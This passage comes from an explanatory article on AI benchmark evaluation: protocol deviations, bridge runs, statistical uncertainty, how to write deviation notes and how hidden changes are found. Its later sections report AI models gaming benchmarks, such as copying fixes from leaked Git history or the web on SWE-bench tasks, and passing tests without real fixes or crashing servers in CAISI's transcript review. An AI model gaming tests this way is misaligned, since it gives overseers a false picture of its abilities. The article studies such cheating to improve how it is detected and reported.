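The catalogue also includes "nerfing", where researchers put less effort into tuning the models they compare with their own. The inflation then applies to only one side of the comparison, much as it does when researchers cleaning data review only a model's failures.

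Leech and colleagues think prompt hacking could plausibly be accidental, but they classify harness, runtime and subset hacking as deliberate. That classification seems too strict, at least for harnesses. An engineer who tries three harnesses because the first two keep crashing, and keeps the one with the highest score, may not realize that the choice inflated the result. The paper doesn't estimate how common any of these practices are or how much they typically add to a score.

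### Bridge runs and METR's Time Horizon 1.1

When a benchmark gets a new version, evaluators need bridge runs, which are reruns of earlier models on the new version, so that they can compare old and new scores. A paired comparison for one model isn't enough, because the new version may raise some models' scores and lower others'.

For *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 by adding 73 and removing 15. It also updated 53 tasks, changing the definition, the estimate of how long a human would take, or both. Most of the removed or updated tasks had confusing descriptions, faulty scorers or easy opportunities for reward hacking. The number of tasks that take a human at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, though METR had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. At the same time, METR switched from its own evaluation software, Vivaria,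 to Inspect.

METR re-estimated time horizons for 14 of the 33 models that had them under the old version. Some of the others were no longer available, some would have needed major changes to the harness, and some had never been close to the frontier. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Old 50% time horizon (minutes) | New 50% time horizon (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0314 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
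| GPT-4 1106 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, so no single conversion factor could have turned the old estimates into the new ones. These shifts also made progress look faster. For models released since 2023, the doubling time of the frontier time horizon dropped from 165 days to 131. Part of that drop may come from the choice of models, because METR fitted the new trend to fewer of them.

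METR also tried to separate the effect of the new tasks from that of the new software. For three models it had results for all four combinations of old and new tasks and software. These are the estimates for OpenAI's o3, in minutes:

| | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| **Old tasks** | 94 | 78 |
| **New tasks** | 116 | 119 |

The switch to Inspect lowered the estimate by 16 minutes on the old tasks and raised it by 3 on the new ones, so the software had no consistent effect. The new tasks raised the estimate under both systems. An evaluator who had run only the top-left and bottom-right combinations would have seen an increase of 25 minutes without knowing what caused it.

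METR also made paired comparisons, running five models on the old tasks with both systems. GPT-4o and o3 had significantly higher success rates under Vivaria, possibly because its prompts suited them better. METR concluded that most of the changes in the published estimates came from the new tasks and from chance. It also noted that the new time horizons fell within the old confidence intervals, but acknowledged that this is a weak check, because those intervals allow for drawing a completely different set of tasks, while the old and new suites share most of their tasks.

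A change in analysis can take much less work to measure. In March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, an extra term that had made every curve too shallow. METR could refit the curves to saved results without rerunning any models. The correction lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones.

METR has since extended its tests again. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues present the update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

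The Terminal-Bench (2026) team also made bridge runs when it fixed 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks for version 2.1. Some tasks relied on online resources that had changed, some allowed too little memory or time, and others had instructions that didn't match their tests. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* reports results on both versions for 14 combinations of agent and model. Most scored higher on the new version. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained the most, at 12.1 points, which is equivalent to passing about 11 more of the 89 tasks.

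Since version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's version numbers have shown what evaluators must do to keep results comparable. A new first number means that the tasks, prompts or resources have changed and agents must run again. A new second number means that only the scorer has changed, so regrading saved work is enough. A new third number, used for changes such as documentation corrections, means that old results remain comparable. Under this system, version 2.1 would have needed a new first number, because it changed instructions and resources.

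Version 4.0 also removed two tasks that every recent model tested had solved in five out of five attempts. Removing such tasks makes room for harder ones, but it lowers scores slightly even if the models perform as before. A model that had passed 60 of 100 tasks, including those two, would now pass 58 of 98, or 59.2%.

### Accuracy on these items and on similar ones

METR thinks its new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty from the old ones, so the time horizon now measures a slightly different quantity. To decide whether that matters, an evaluator has to know whether the score is meant to describe one list of items or a whole class of problems. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a quantity for each. Benchmark accuracy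 is a model's performance on the fixed set of items in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy is its performance on all potential items similar to those.

Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy may have the same best estimate, but the uncertainty differs. For example, DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, so the average has a standard error of about 0.5 points as a measure of benchmark accuracy. As a measure of generalized accuracy, its standard error is about 1.6 points, because a different sample of 500 similar items might have been easier or harder. More runs would reduce the first standard error towards zero but barely affect the second, which depends mostly on the number of items.

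Evaluators often calculate a standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the item results by the square root of the number of items. According to NIST's *New Report*, this method is valid for generalized accuracy but makes the interval too wide for benchmark accuracy. NIST tested 22 models on three benchmarks and found that some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The report also demonstrates a statistical model that estimates each item's difficulty and each AI model's ability. This approach gives narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but requires more assumptions about the data.

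The same distinction applies to the effect of a deviation. An evaluator can use repeated runs to estimate how much a longer time limit helped on these 500 items, as precisely as the budget allows. To claim that longer limits help on coding problems in general, the evaluator must also account for uncertainty from the choice of items. The standard error for paired comparisons given above includes that uncertainty, so it is somewhat too large for a claim about the 500 items alone.

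The reason for excluding items can matter more than their number. For benchmark accuracy, Epoch AI's 16 missing items leave a gap of at most 3.2 points. For generalized accuracy, the score may be less informative about software whose tests need network access, because Epoch AI excluded some of the items for that reason. Losing 16 items at random would hardly matter, since the other 484 would still be a fair sample.

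## Writing the note in the evaluation report

A deviation log can run to dozens of entries, and most readers of an evaluation report will never open it. They see the score and what the evaluator wrote next to it, so the evaluator has to condense the log into a short note that lets them decide how to interpret the score.

### What the note contains

A complete note contains seven pieces of information:

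1. **The specified test.** This includes the benchmark's version, items and metric as well as its name. Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, take the claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH, a family of mathematics benchmarks. They trace the figure to accuracy on the advanced part of a benchmark called MATH-500, as published by the firm Artificial Analysis. Someone who read only "MATH" could easily compare it with a score on different problems.
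2. **The change**, with the old and new settings.
3. **The date and the reason**, as the deviation log gives them.
4. **What the evaluator knew.** The reader needs to know whether anyone involved in the decision had already seen the model's results.
5. **The extent**, meaning how many items the change affected and which models.
6. **The score both ways.** If the evaluator ran the test only one way, the highest and lowest possible scores for the other way are the next best thing.
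7. **What remains unknown.** For example, the evaluator may have measured the effect on one model only, or nobody may have checked the remaining items.

Evaluators probably leave out the sixth piece most often, because it can require a second run. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a case where it would have changed the conclusion. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, asks models to find the problem in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI reported testing its o3 model in a format where the model picks a single correct answer. In that format, o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59%, so o3 seemed no better at virology than o1. SecureBio later tested both models in the format it recommends, where the model has to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%.

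OpenAI had disclosed the format, but few readers would guess from "single select multiple choice" that it might hide a difference of nine points. OpenAI could not have compared its format with the one SecureBio recommended, because SecureBio published its recommendation after the report. A sentence on what the easier format might hide would still have helped.

A change can also affect some metrics much more than others. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) gives an example from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark with grading errors. The researchers were measuring whether agents can tell which tasks they will complete correctly. An agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. When the researchers removed the tasks with known grading errors, this measure improved for almost every agent. An evaluator who reports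 several metrics should therefore report each one with and without the change, since other metrics can change a lot even when accuracy changes little.

### Beside the number or in an appendix

The report should disclose a change beside a number if the change could alter a conclusion drawn from that number. To check this, the evaluator adds up the largest plausible effects of all the changes and compares the total with the smallest margin that matters, such as the lead over a rival model. If the total is more than half that margin, the evaluator discloses the changes beside the number. The cut-off of half is arbitrary, but a lead that might be half as large is already a different finding. An evaluator who fixes the cut-off in the plan also can't adjust it later to hide an awkward change.

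Suppose a new model leads an earlier one by 3.0 points on 500 items. The evaluator dropped two items, which could change the lead by at most 0.4 points. A new version of the judging model could account for another 0.5, and a longer time limit for 0.3. The total of 1.2 points is less than half the lead, so the details can go in an appendix. The score still needs a short note beside it, such as "We made three small changes, one of them after the results were known, that together could change the lead by at most 1.2 points; see Appendix B." If the lead were only 2.0 points, the full note would belong beside the score. The effects need to be added together because an evaluator could otherwise make ten changes, each too small to mention, whose combined effect exceeds the lead.

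Even if a report on a single model makes no comparisons, its readers will compare the model with others, so the gap to the nearest competitor on the public leaderboard is a sensible margin.

A change to what the benchmark measures should be reported beside the score, however small its effect. For example, a reader who cares about speed needs to know about the four-hour limit that Anthropic used on Terminal-Bench. The note beside the score should also mention a budget that was still limiting the model when the run ended. OpenAI's playbook for outside evaluators cites a UK AISI test in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on simulated cyberattacks by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. It advises evaluators to describe a result limited by the budget as a lower bound on what the model can do.

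On tests of dangerous capabilities, a low score makes a model look better, so an evaluator who shortens the time limit on a test of bioweapons knowledge may make the model look safer than it is. The margin to use for these tests is the gap between the model's score and the score at which the developer would treat it as dangerous.

The note should also accompany the number wherever it reappears, including in charts and announcements. Reed and colleagues did this when they added human experts' scores to Google DeepMind's chart of Gemini 2.5 Pro's results. The experts had taken the harder version of the virology test, and Gemini the single-answer version. They stated this difference in the caption so that readers wouldn't mistake the two bars for a fair comparison.

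### Three notes on one result

The 500-item example from the discussion of one-sided cleaning shows how much the wording of the note matters. The model passed 300 items, and a full review would find faults in 60 of the items it failed and 40 of the items it passed. Suppose the developer also tested its previous model, which passed 270 items, including 15 of those 60 and 23 of those 40.

The first note is misleading:

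> Score: 68.2% (previous model: 58.0%). Following a quality review of the benchmark, the score excludes items with faulty tests.

The engineers reviewed only the new model's failures, and the 40 faulty passes are still in the score. Readers of the note will assume that the whole benchmark was reviewed and that no known type of fault remains. The note also omits the number of excluded items, so readers can't calculate how far the exclusion might have moved the result. A check for false statements would not catch the problem, because nothing in the note is plainly false.

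The second note is true but inadequate:

> The model scored 68.2% on 440 of the 500 items, and the previous model scored 58.0% on the same items. Engineers found faulty tests in the other 60 items and excluded those items for both models.

This is an improvement, because a reader can work out that the new model passed 300 items and that its score on all 500 must be between 60.0% and 72.0%. But the reader cannot tell that the model failed every excluded item, which puts its true score at 60.0%.

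The exclusion is unfair, even though it covers the same items for both models, because the engineers chose those items from the new model's failures. It removed 15 of the previous model's passes and none of the new model's. The new model leads by 6.0 points on the full benchmark and by 10.2 points on the remaining 440 items. A reader would have to know how the engineers found the faults to see that the exclusion was unfair.

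The third note is good:

> **The new model scored 60.0% on all 500 items of version 1.2, and the previous model scored 54.0%.** Without the 100 items that have faulty tests, the scores are 65.0% and 58.0%. The plan did not allow for exclusions. On 12 November 2026, after seeing both models' results, two engineers checked all 500 items because several solutions that looked correct had failed. They found faults in 60 items that the new model had failed and 40 that it had passed, and excluded all 100 for both models. Nobody has repaired the tests. With repaired tests, the new model's answers could score from 52.0% to 72.0% on all 500 items. Appendix C lists each excluded item, its fault and both models' results.

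The score on the specified test comes first, so anyone who copies only the first figure will copy the right one. The note discloses that the engineers knew the results, and a sceptical reader can use the appendix to put back any item whose removal looks unjustified. The new model leads by 6.0 or 7.0 points, depending on the treatment, so the main conclusion holds with or without the cleaning.

Better wording alone would not have produced this note, because someone had to review the 300 passes. A team without time for that can still be honest:

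> The model scored 60.0% across all 500 items. Engineers reviewed the 200 items it failed and found faulty tests in 60. They did not review the items it passed, so no fair cleaned score is available.

### What published guidance asks for

Several bodies have published guidance on reporting evaluations, but little of it deals with changes to a benchmark. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for model reports, the documents in which developers describe a new model's safety tests. It covers benchmarks of chemical and biological knowledge and drew on consultation with 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. OpenAI published its playbook in May 2026.

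*Best Practice*, by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is a guide for outside evaluators on automated tests. The network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the guide in July as the network's first document. Canada's department for innovation and industry, ISED, has added its own advice in *What information should AI evaluators share?*

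In the United States, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presented a draft called AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026, with comments due by 31 March. The European Union has a voluntary Code of Practice for companies that develop general-purpose AI models.

| Guidance | Written for | Closest request to a deviation note | Are deviations addressed explicitly? |
|---|---|---|---|
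| STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues | Developers' reports on chemical and biological tests | Note any departure from the benchmark's standard method | Yes |
| Playbook, by OpenAI | Outside evaluators | Report changes of harness between evaluations, and how cheating or refusals affected the scoring | Partly |
| Best practice, by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Outside evaluators | Document each change to the protocol, the reason and the effect on results | Yes, in the evaluator's records |
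| Advice on sharing, by ISED | All evaluators | Report limitations and possible sources of error | No |
| Draft AI 800-2, by NIST | Technical staff who evaluate AI | Document settings, share results for each item and qualify claims | Not in the practices that Princeton University describes |
| Code of Practice, European Union | Developers of general-purpose models | Show that evaluations are valid and reproducible | By implication |

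STREAM's request to report departures from the standard method is easy to miss because the one-page checklist leaves it out. Reed and colleagues include the request in the criterion on scoring and illustrate it with the virology test, but the checklist summarises that criterion as a question about item type and scoring method. A developer who worked only from the checklist could answer "multiple choice, one correct answer", as OpenAI did for o3, and assume that was enough.

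McCaslin and colleagues complain that some model reports significantly alter published benchmarks without clearly explaining the changes. Their example is ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory procedures that OpenAI changed from multiple choice to open-ended answers to make it harder and more realistic. The example is odd because Reed and colleagues judge that OpenAI explained this change very clearly.

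The network's document comes closest to describing what a good note contains. It advises evaluators who adjust prompts, settings or grading rubrics to record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. They should also record the settings they discarded, which would show how many attempts preceded the reported score. When they find a fault, they should document it, consider whether to rerun the affected part, and record what they did. But most of this advice is about the evaluator's own records. The document says that such records let others judge whether a test was fair, but it doesn't specify how much of them to publish.

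Following the network's advice can itself create a deviation. The network suggests adjusting the set-up on 70% to 80% of the items and using the rest only for the final score. On a 500-item benchmark, that score would cover just 100 to 150 items. For a model that passes 60% of the items, the standard error from the choice of items would rise from 2.2 percentage points on 500 items to 4.4 on 125. The split keeps the scored items out of tuning, but the evaluator has to say that the score comes from a quarter of the benchmark.

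ISED's advice is most useful on uncertainty and independence. It asks evaluators to give confidence intervals and to disclose any relationship with the developer. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval from 74% to 89%, so a rival with 87 correct answers may be no better. An evaluator could follow every item in ISED's list and still leave out a change made halfway through the run, unless they considered it a limitation.

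According to Princeton University, the NIST draft recommends that evaluators report results for individual items as well as totals, and it treats releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. Item-level results and transcripts would both help readers check a deviation note. NIST does not seem to have issued a final version. Its list of AI updates showed none in early December 2026, but this is weak evidence because the list doesn't visibly include the January announcement either.

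The network points to an appendix of the European Code that requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Nobody can reproduce a score from a description that leaves out a change to the scorer, so developers would have to document deviations to meet the reproducibility requirement. But the requirement leaves open whether they have to put those deviations in a public report.

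None of STREAM's checklist, OpenAI's list or the network's document asks evaluators whether they had seen the results when they made a change. STREAM touches on the issue by asking developers to state what evidence would prove their conclusions wrong and whether they registered those conditions in advance. Of the guidance discussed so far, PREP-Eval deals most directly with departures from a plan, since its last phase requires an explanation of each one. An evaluator can keep the records described in the network's document during the work, use STREAM's criteria for the report and add a sentence on what the team knew when it made each change.

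### What developers report in practice

Reed and colleagues checked three model reports from spring 2025 against STREAM: OpenAI's for o3, Anthropic's for Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two analysts independently judged whether the report met each criterion fully, partly or not at all. All three authors then settled disagreements and sent the results to the companies for comment.

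STREAM's checklist has 28 questions, but some are alternatives, such as the separate sets for human and automated graders. Merging the alternatives leaves 23 criteria, which is apparently how Reed and colleagues arrived at their total. Eight of the 23 were fully met by at least one report, another eight were met only partly, and seven were not met by any report.

Individual reports did worse than this combined picture. The table shows how many of the applicable criteria they met at least partly.

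| Model report | Criteria met at least partly |
|---|---|
| o3, for ProtocolQA | 11 of 20 |
| o3, for long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Claude 4, best result for any test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, best result for any test | 5 of 19 |

Two of the seven unmet criteria are directly relevant to deviations. No report gave full details of elicitation, the methods an evaluator uses to get the best performance out of a model. Without those details, readers can't tell whether the set-up differed from the standard one. No report specified what would count against its conclusions either, so a developer could change its standard of evidence after seeing the results without anyone outside noticing.

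STREAM came out after the reports, so these figures don't show that the companies broke any rules. The comparison's three authors had also helped to write the standard, and they acknowledge that applying it takes judgement. But they chose reports that were among the most detailed available, and some other companies had published no report for their leading models, so the typical report of that time was probably less complete. Developers may have improved their reporting since then.

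In a much larger survey, Ghosh and colleagues collected 101,843 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and checked how much information accompanied each one. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the report lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result, such as the temperature, the maximum output length or the prompt template. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation in their scheme.

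Where a developer and an outside evaluator had both reported comparable results, the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the settings and the developers' records contained none. Some of this gap may come from how the data were collected. The data on runs come from Every Eval Ever, the shared collection of results described earlier, and a setting that a developer mentions in the text of a long report may never have been entered in the corresponding field.

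For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one organisation had published a result. Readers can therefore rarely detect a changed test by comparing scores, and a note from the evaluator may be their only source of information. When several organisations reported the same metric, their results differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. The organisations may have had good reasons for using different set-ups, but without notes a reader can't tell a justified difference from a mistake.

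Even a complete Evaluation Card, the standard record that Ghosh and colleagues propose, would not include a deviation note. They deliberately left out decisions such as fixes made during a run, because asking for information that evaluators seldom publish might discourage them from using the card. They expect the card to link to other records, such as pre-registrations, that cover those decisions. That is a reasonable way to get a format adopted, but a complete card doesn't show that the evaluator ran the test as specified.

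### Objections to publishing the note

Many notes will go unread. Ghosh and colleagues observe that evaluators have never widely adopted documentation forms and checklists, partly because these duplicate existing work, and there is little reason to think readers are more enthusiastic about them. Scores also get separated from their notes when someone copies a figure into a leaderboard or a slide without the explanation.

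An evaluator can plan for this by choosing a headline figure that is still correct without its note. In the example, that figure is 60.0%, because 65.0% is not a score on the benchmark named beside it. If the cleaned score has to be the main result, its label should include the change, as in "65.0% on the 400-item cleaned subset". People who copy a result are more likely to keep a label than a footnote.

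A note can also be useful even if very few people read it. Reed and colleagues could explain why o3 and o1 had tied on the virology test because OpenAI's report named the answer format. Most readers of that report probably skipped this detail, but anyone who reads the explanation benefits from it.

The disadvantage to honest evaluators is harder to deal with. Suppose two developers' models get identical results, and one developer publishes the misleading note above while the other publishes the good one. A leaderboard that copies the first figure from each note will list the honest developer's model 8.2 points lower. The psychology editors mentioned earlier were harsher on undisclosed deviations, but that matters only if someone is likely to find them. For most benchmark scores, nobody else has published a result that could arouse suspicion.

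McCaslin and colleagues argue that transparent reporting builds public trust in AI companies, and they warn of industries that lost it, citing Volkswagen's manipulated emissions tests and Merck's concealment of data on the painkiller Vioxx. They may be right, but trust in the industry benefits every company, including those that disclose nothing, so it gives a single developer little reason to publish a lower score than its rivals.

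It would help more to require every report to include the line "Deviations from the published benchmark", followed by a list or the word "none". Readers could then see which developers had left it out. Writing "none" after dropping 60 items would be a false statement, which is riskier for a company than an omission. Leaderboard operators could require the line before they accept a score, and could rank models only by their results on the specified test. The honest developer in the example would then tie with its rival at 60.0%.

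Such a rule would probably require every developer to add something to its report. Reed and colleagues found that, for the virology test, Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no labelled intervals.

Evaluators have good reason to keep some benchmark material secret. A published test question can end up in later models' training data, and a question about making a pathogen could help someone make it. ISED advises evaluators to withhold such material and to distinguish three audiences. The public gets enough information to understand the result, trusted bodies such as government institutes can see sensitive details under controls, and the developer may need the full findings to fix its model.

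Even then, most of a deviation note can be public. The number of items dropped, the date of the decision and the score both ways reveal nothing about a pathogen. Only the content of the items and sometimes the nature of the fault need protection. Under STREAM, the developer gives the sensitive details to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and includes a statement from that body in the report. In their comparison, Reed and colleagues gave credit for information withheld on security grounds if the report included such a statement.

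Anthropic's report on Claude 4 includes a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. Reed and colleagues object that its short description doesn't reveal whether the questions ask for facts or for planning, and they suggest publishing one example, with parts blacked out if necessary. On a test that small, each item is worth 3 points, so even a minor exclusion deserves a note. For a hypothetical secret test of the same size, it might read:

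> The model scored 77.4% (24 of 31 items). The full test has 33 items, but before the run, two reviewers found errors in the answer key for two of them and excluded those items for all models. On the full test, the score would be between 72.7% and 78.8%. A government AI safety institute has examined both items and agrees that their keys were wrong.

This note gives a would-be attacker no useful information, but it shows readers that the exclusion could have raised the score by at most 4.7 points. Readers have to trust the institute, so a real note should name the institute and, in line with ISED's advice on conflicts of interest, disclose any payment or other tie between it and the developer.

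## How undisclosed changes are discovered and corrected

If a developer leaves the deviation note out of a report, the change will often go unnoticed, because most benchmark scores have no second result to compare them with. People usually discover such changes by rerunning or regrading the test, reading the trajectories, comparing the tested model with the released one, or noticing scores that make no sense.

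A discrepancy doesn't prove that the developer changed anything. If the benchmark is faulty, a developer can follow every instruction and still publish a wrong score. When the developer did make a change, readers can't tell from the score whether they meant to mislead anyone or just failed to check.

### Rerunning and regrading

Outsiders can often regrade the answers a developer has submitted. *UTBoost* (2025) presents a tool that writes extra tests for SWE-bench items, runs them on both the reference solution and a submitted patch, and flags the item as suspicious if the two behave differently. With this tool, *UTBoost* found 176 patches in SWE-bench Lite, a 300-item subset, and 169 in SWE-bench Verified that the original scorer had wrongly passed. The patches come from many submissions, so these counts can't be converted into a score change for any one model.

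The developers who made those submissions hadn't altered anything, since the fault was in the benchmark's tests. The natural correction is to add the new tests to the benchmark and regrade every submission. But someone should first check that the new tests don't reject correct patches that differ from the reference solution. Otherwise the repair could introduce narrow tests like those OpenAI found in its audits.

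A full rerun, such as the Center for AI Safety's test of GPT-5.4, can reveal a gap but not its cause. CAISI's *Background* describes a more targeted check by the data company Scale AI, which had caught models searching the internet for answers to benchmark questions. When Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%.

### Reading the trajectories

IQuestLab, the AI research division of a Beijing hedge fund, released the IQuest-Coder-V1 family of coding models on 1 January 2026. According to AICybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1* (2026), a review on a technology blog, the 40-billion-parameter model was initially reported to score 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified, which would have put it ahead of Claude Opus 4.5, at 80.9%.

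IQuestLab had published the model's trajectories, and outside readers found the explanation in them within days. Each SWE-bench item provides the old code as a Git repository, which stores the project's whole history in a hidden folder, so the later fix stays in the copy unless someone deletes it. The model had searched that folder for future commits and read the solutions.

The fault originated in the benchmark, where the SWE-bench team's code for removing the later history did not remove all of it. A team member had earlier called this "a classic bug" on the forum Hacker News, and a colleague added that it had gone unnoticed partly because only more recent models seemed to exploit it. The team patched the code, but IQuestLab had used outdated container images that still contained the fault. It then reran the benchmark in the official environment and published a corrected score of 76.2%.

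The 5.2-point drop equals 26 of the 500 items. Some of it could be chance, since two runs of an unchanged set-up often differ by a point or two, but a drop this large probably came mostly from the leaked history.

Carelessness seems a better explanation than deceit. One commenter in the Hacker News thread about the model was inclined to assume an honest oversight because IQuestLab had published the trajectories, and a developer trying to hide the copying would be unlikely to publish them. Another commenter agreed, but argued that the researchers could have caught the problem by looking at their own outputs. The benchmark's maintainers caused the leak, but IQuestLab was responsible for using the current version and for checking a surprisingly good result before announcing it.

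SWE-Bench Pro had a similar weakness on a larger scale. *63% of Top SWE-Bench Wins Were Lookups, Not Solves* (2026), by the software vendor Hyrax, reports that Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, examined 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. In 57% of them, the model had found the merged fix or the repaired file on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it had extracted the fix from the Git history supplied with the item. The model's score dropped by 14 points when Cursor deleted the history and cut off internet access.

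Hyrax's own figures suggest a milder conclusion than its claim that companies that chose a coding tool by this score "bought lookup speed, not reasoning". If the original score was between 70% and 80%, the 63% of successes that were copied would account for 44 to 50 points. A loss of only 14 points would mean that the model could solve roughly 70% of the copied items without help. The model in Dan and colleagues' test still passed a similar share, two-thirds, without GitHub. The score was therefore inflated by a large margin, but by much less than the share of copied answers suggests.

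The loophole was in the test environment, so a developer could report an inflated SWE-Bench Pro score without altering anything. The people who ran the benchmark and the leaderboards had to make the correction. Dan and colleagues closed the loophole in version 2. In mid-June 2026, before OpenAI withdrew its recommendation, Artificial Analysis replaced the original version in its coding index with DeepSWE, a test from the company Datacurve.

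The Decoder reports that Codex with GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 points on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on the index's other tests. This was a warning sign, because a model that doesn't look for leaked solutions will do badly against models that do, though the score alone can't show that this was the reason.

Deleting the Git history doesn't remove every clue to a bug's fix. Cursor describes an item about a 2019 bug in the data-processing program jq. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq installed in the container, but the container was built after the bug was fixed. Epoch AI deletes all Git history from after the original complaint and blocks network access. This closes the two routes to a known fix that Cursor observed most often, but an evaluator would still have to read some trajectories to find others.

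### A tested model that differs from the released one

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download on 5 April 2025. Its announcement gave a rating of 1417, high enough for second place, on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The rating came from a different version from the one people could download. The announcement called it an "experimental chat version", and a note under a chart described it as optimised for conversation.

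Users soon noticed that the version on LMArena wrote longer answers with many more emojis. LMArena said that Meta's interpretation of its policy didn't match what it expected from developers, and that Meta should have made clearer that the model had been customised to appeal to voters. It published more than 2,000 of the comparisons so that people could judge the answers themselves, and tightened its policy. It also added the downloadable model to the site, where it ranked 32nd.

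Meta replied that it experiments with many custom variants and that this one happened to do well on LMArena. It also denied a separate rumour that it had trained Llama 4 on test questions. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* in January 2026 that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results.

Unlike IQuestLab's use of outdated images, Meta's choice of model was deliberate. Meta had partly disclosed the difference, but in a place where few people would understand what it meant. A reader who saw "Llama 4 Maverick" beside a rating would assume that the rated model was the one they could download.

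*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants on LMArena before the release. Developers could try several variants and publish only the best result. As with trying several prompts, luck alone would be expected to put the top score among 27 equally good variants about two standard deviations above their average.

LMArena disputed parts of the paper, replying that testing unreleased models was a published policy open to every developer, and that a developer who submits more models than another hasn't been given an unfair advantage. The first point answers the charge that the policy was secret, but leaderboard readers still couldn't see how many variants a developer had tested for a given rating. Publishing that number with each rating would have let them judge the advantage for themselves.

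### Suspicious patterns in the answers

In November 2025, SWE-bench (2025) published a check for copied solutions. The script removes comments from the submitted patch and the reference solution, ignores files that the reference solution doesn't touch, and tests whether every block of changes in the reference solution appears word for word in the submission. Some matches are expected because a simple bug may have one obvious fix. On SWE-bench Verified, an average of 6.7% of a submission's patches matched exactly, and no submission exceeded 13% apart from one outlier.

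The outlier was a 2024 submission called Honeycomb, with a match rate of 78.7%. This was much higher than the share of items it had solved, which is odd because copying a correct solution should normally earn a pass. The file turned out to contain 2,236 patches rather than 500. The score was based on the 500 that belonged to SWE-bench Verified, and only 16 of those (3.2%) were exact matches.

SWE-bench concluded that someone had probably uploaded the wrong file, accidentally including reference solutions among the extra patches. A reader who had seen only the 78.7% figure would have accused Honeycomb's developers of cheating. The score needed no correction because the maintainers had already removed the submission for an unrelated reason, after asking for a technical report and getting no reply. Honeycomb's developers have therefore not explained what happened.

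SWE-bench planned to run the script on all future submissions and ask for an explanation if more than 20% of the patches matched. This would catch copying on the scale that Dan and colleagues observed, which affected 48% of the items. But a model with an ordinary match rate of 6.7% could copy another 66 of the 500 solutions and stay below the threshold. If it would otherwise have failed those items, its score would be 13 points too high. A model could also evade the check by renaming a variable in each patch.

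Ordinary results tables can contain suspicious patterns too. *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists identical scores for the "instruct" and "thinking" versions of one model on three benchmarks: 76.2, 62.5 and 73.9. On two other agent benchmarks in the same table, the versions differ by 14 and 21 points. Three exact ties are unlikely to be a coincidence. Someone may have copied the figures into the wrong row, or the team may have tested only one version. Readers can't tell which from the table, so the right response is to ask for the results on individual items.

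### CAISI's search through its own transcripts

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates AI models, searched its past evaluation transcripts for cheating. Hamin and Edelman presented the results in November 2025. They count a solution as cheating if it exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator implemented it, in a way that undermines the measurement. This applies whether or not the model understood that it was breaking a rule, because the score is misleading either way.

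In *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, CAISI describes using three language models to review transcripts because it had too many to read by hand. Each model received the transcript, the original grade, the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat on the benchmark, with examples of what to flag and what to ignore. It gave each suspected case of cheating a confidence score from 1 to 10 and cited the relevant messages. CAISI kept cases with an average score of at least 5, and people checked every successful case that it reported.

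| Benchmark | What the models did | Share of transcripts | Models involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, 40 hacking challenges | Found the answer or a walkthrough online | 0.3% | GPT-5 (3 cases), o3 (1) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Read a later version of the code | 0.1% | o3 (2) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Passed the tests without a real fix | 0.2% | o4-mini (5) |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's own version | Crashed a server without using the intended vulnerability | 4.8% | Several, including Opus 4 and GPT-4o |

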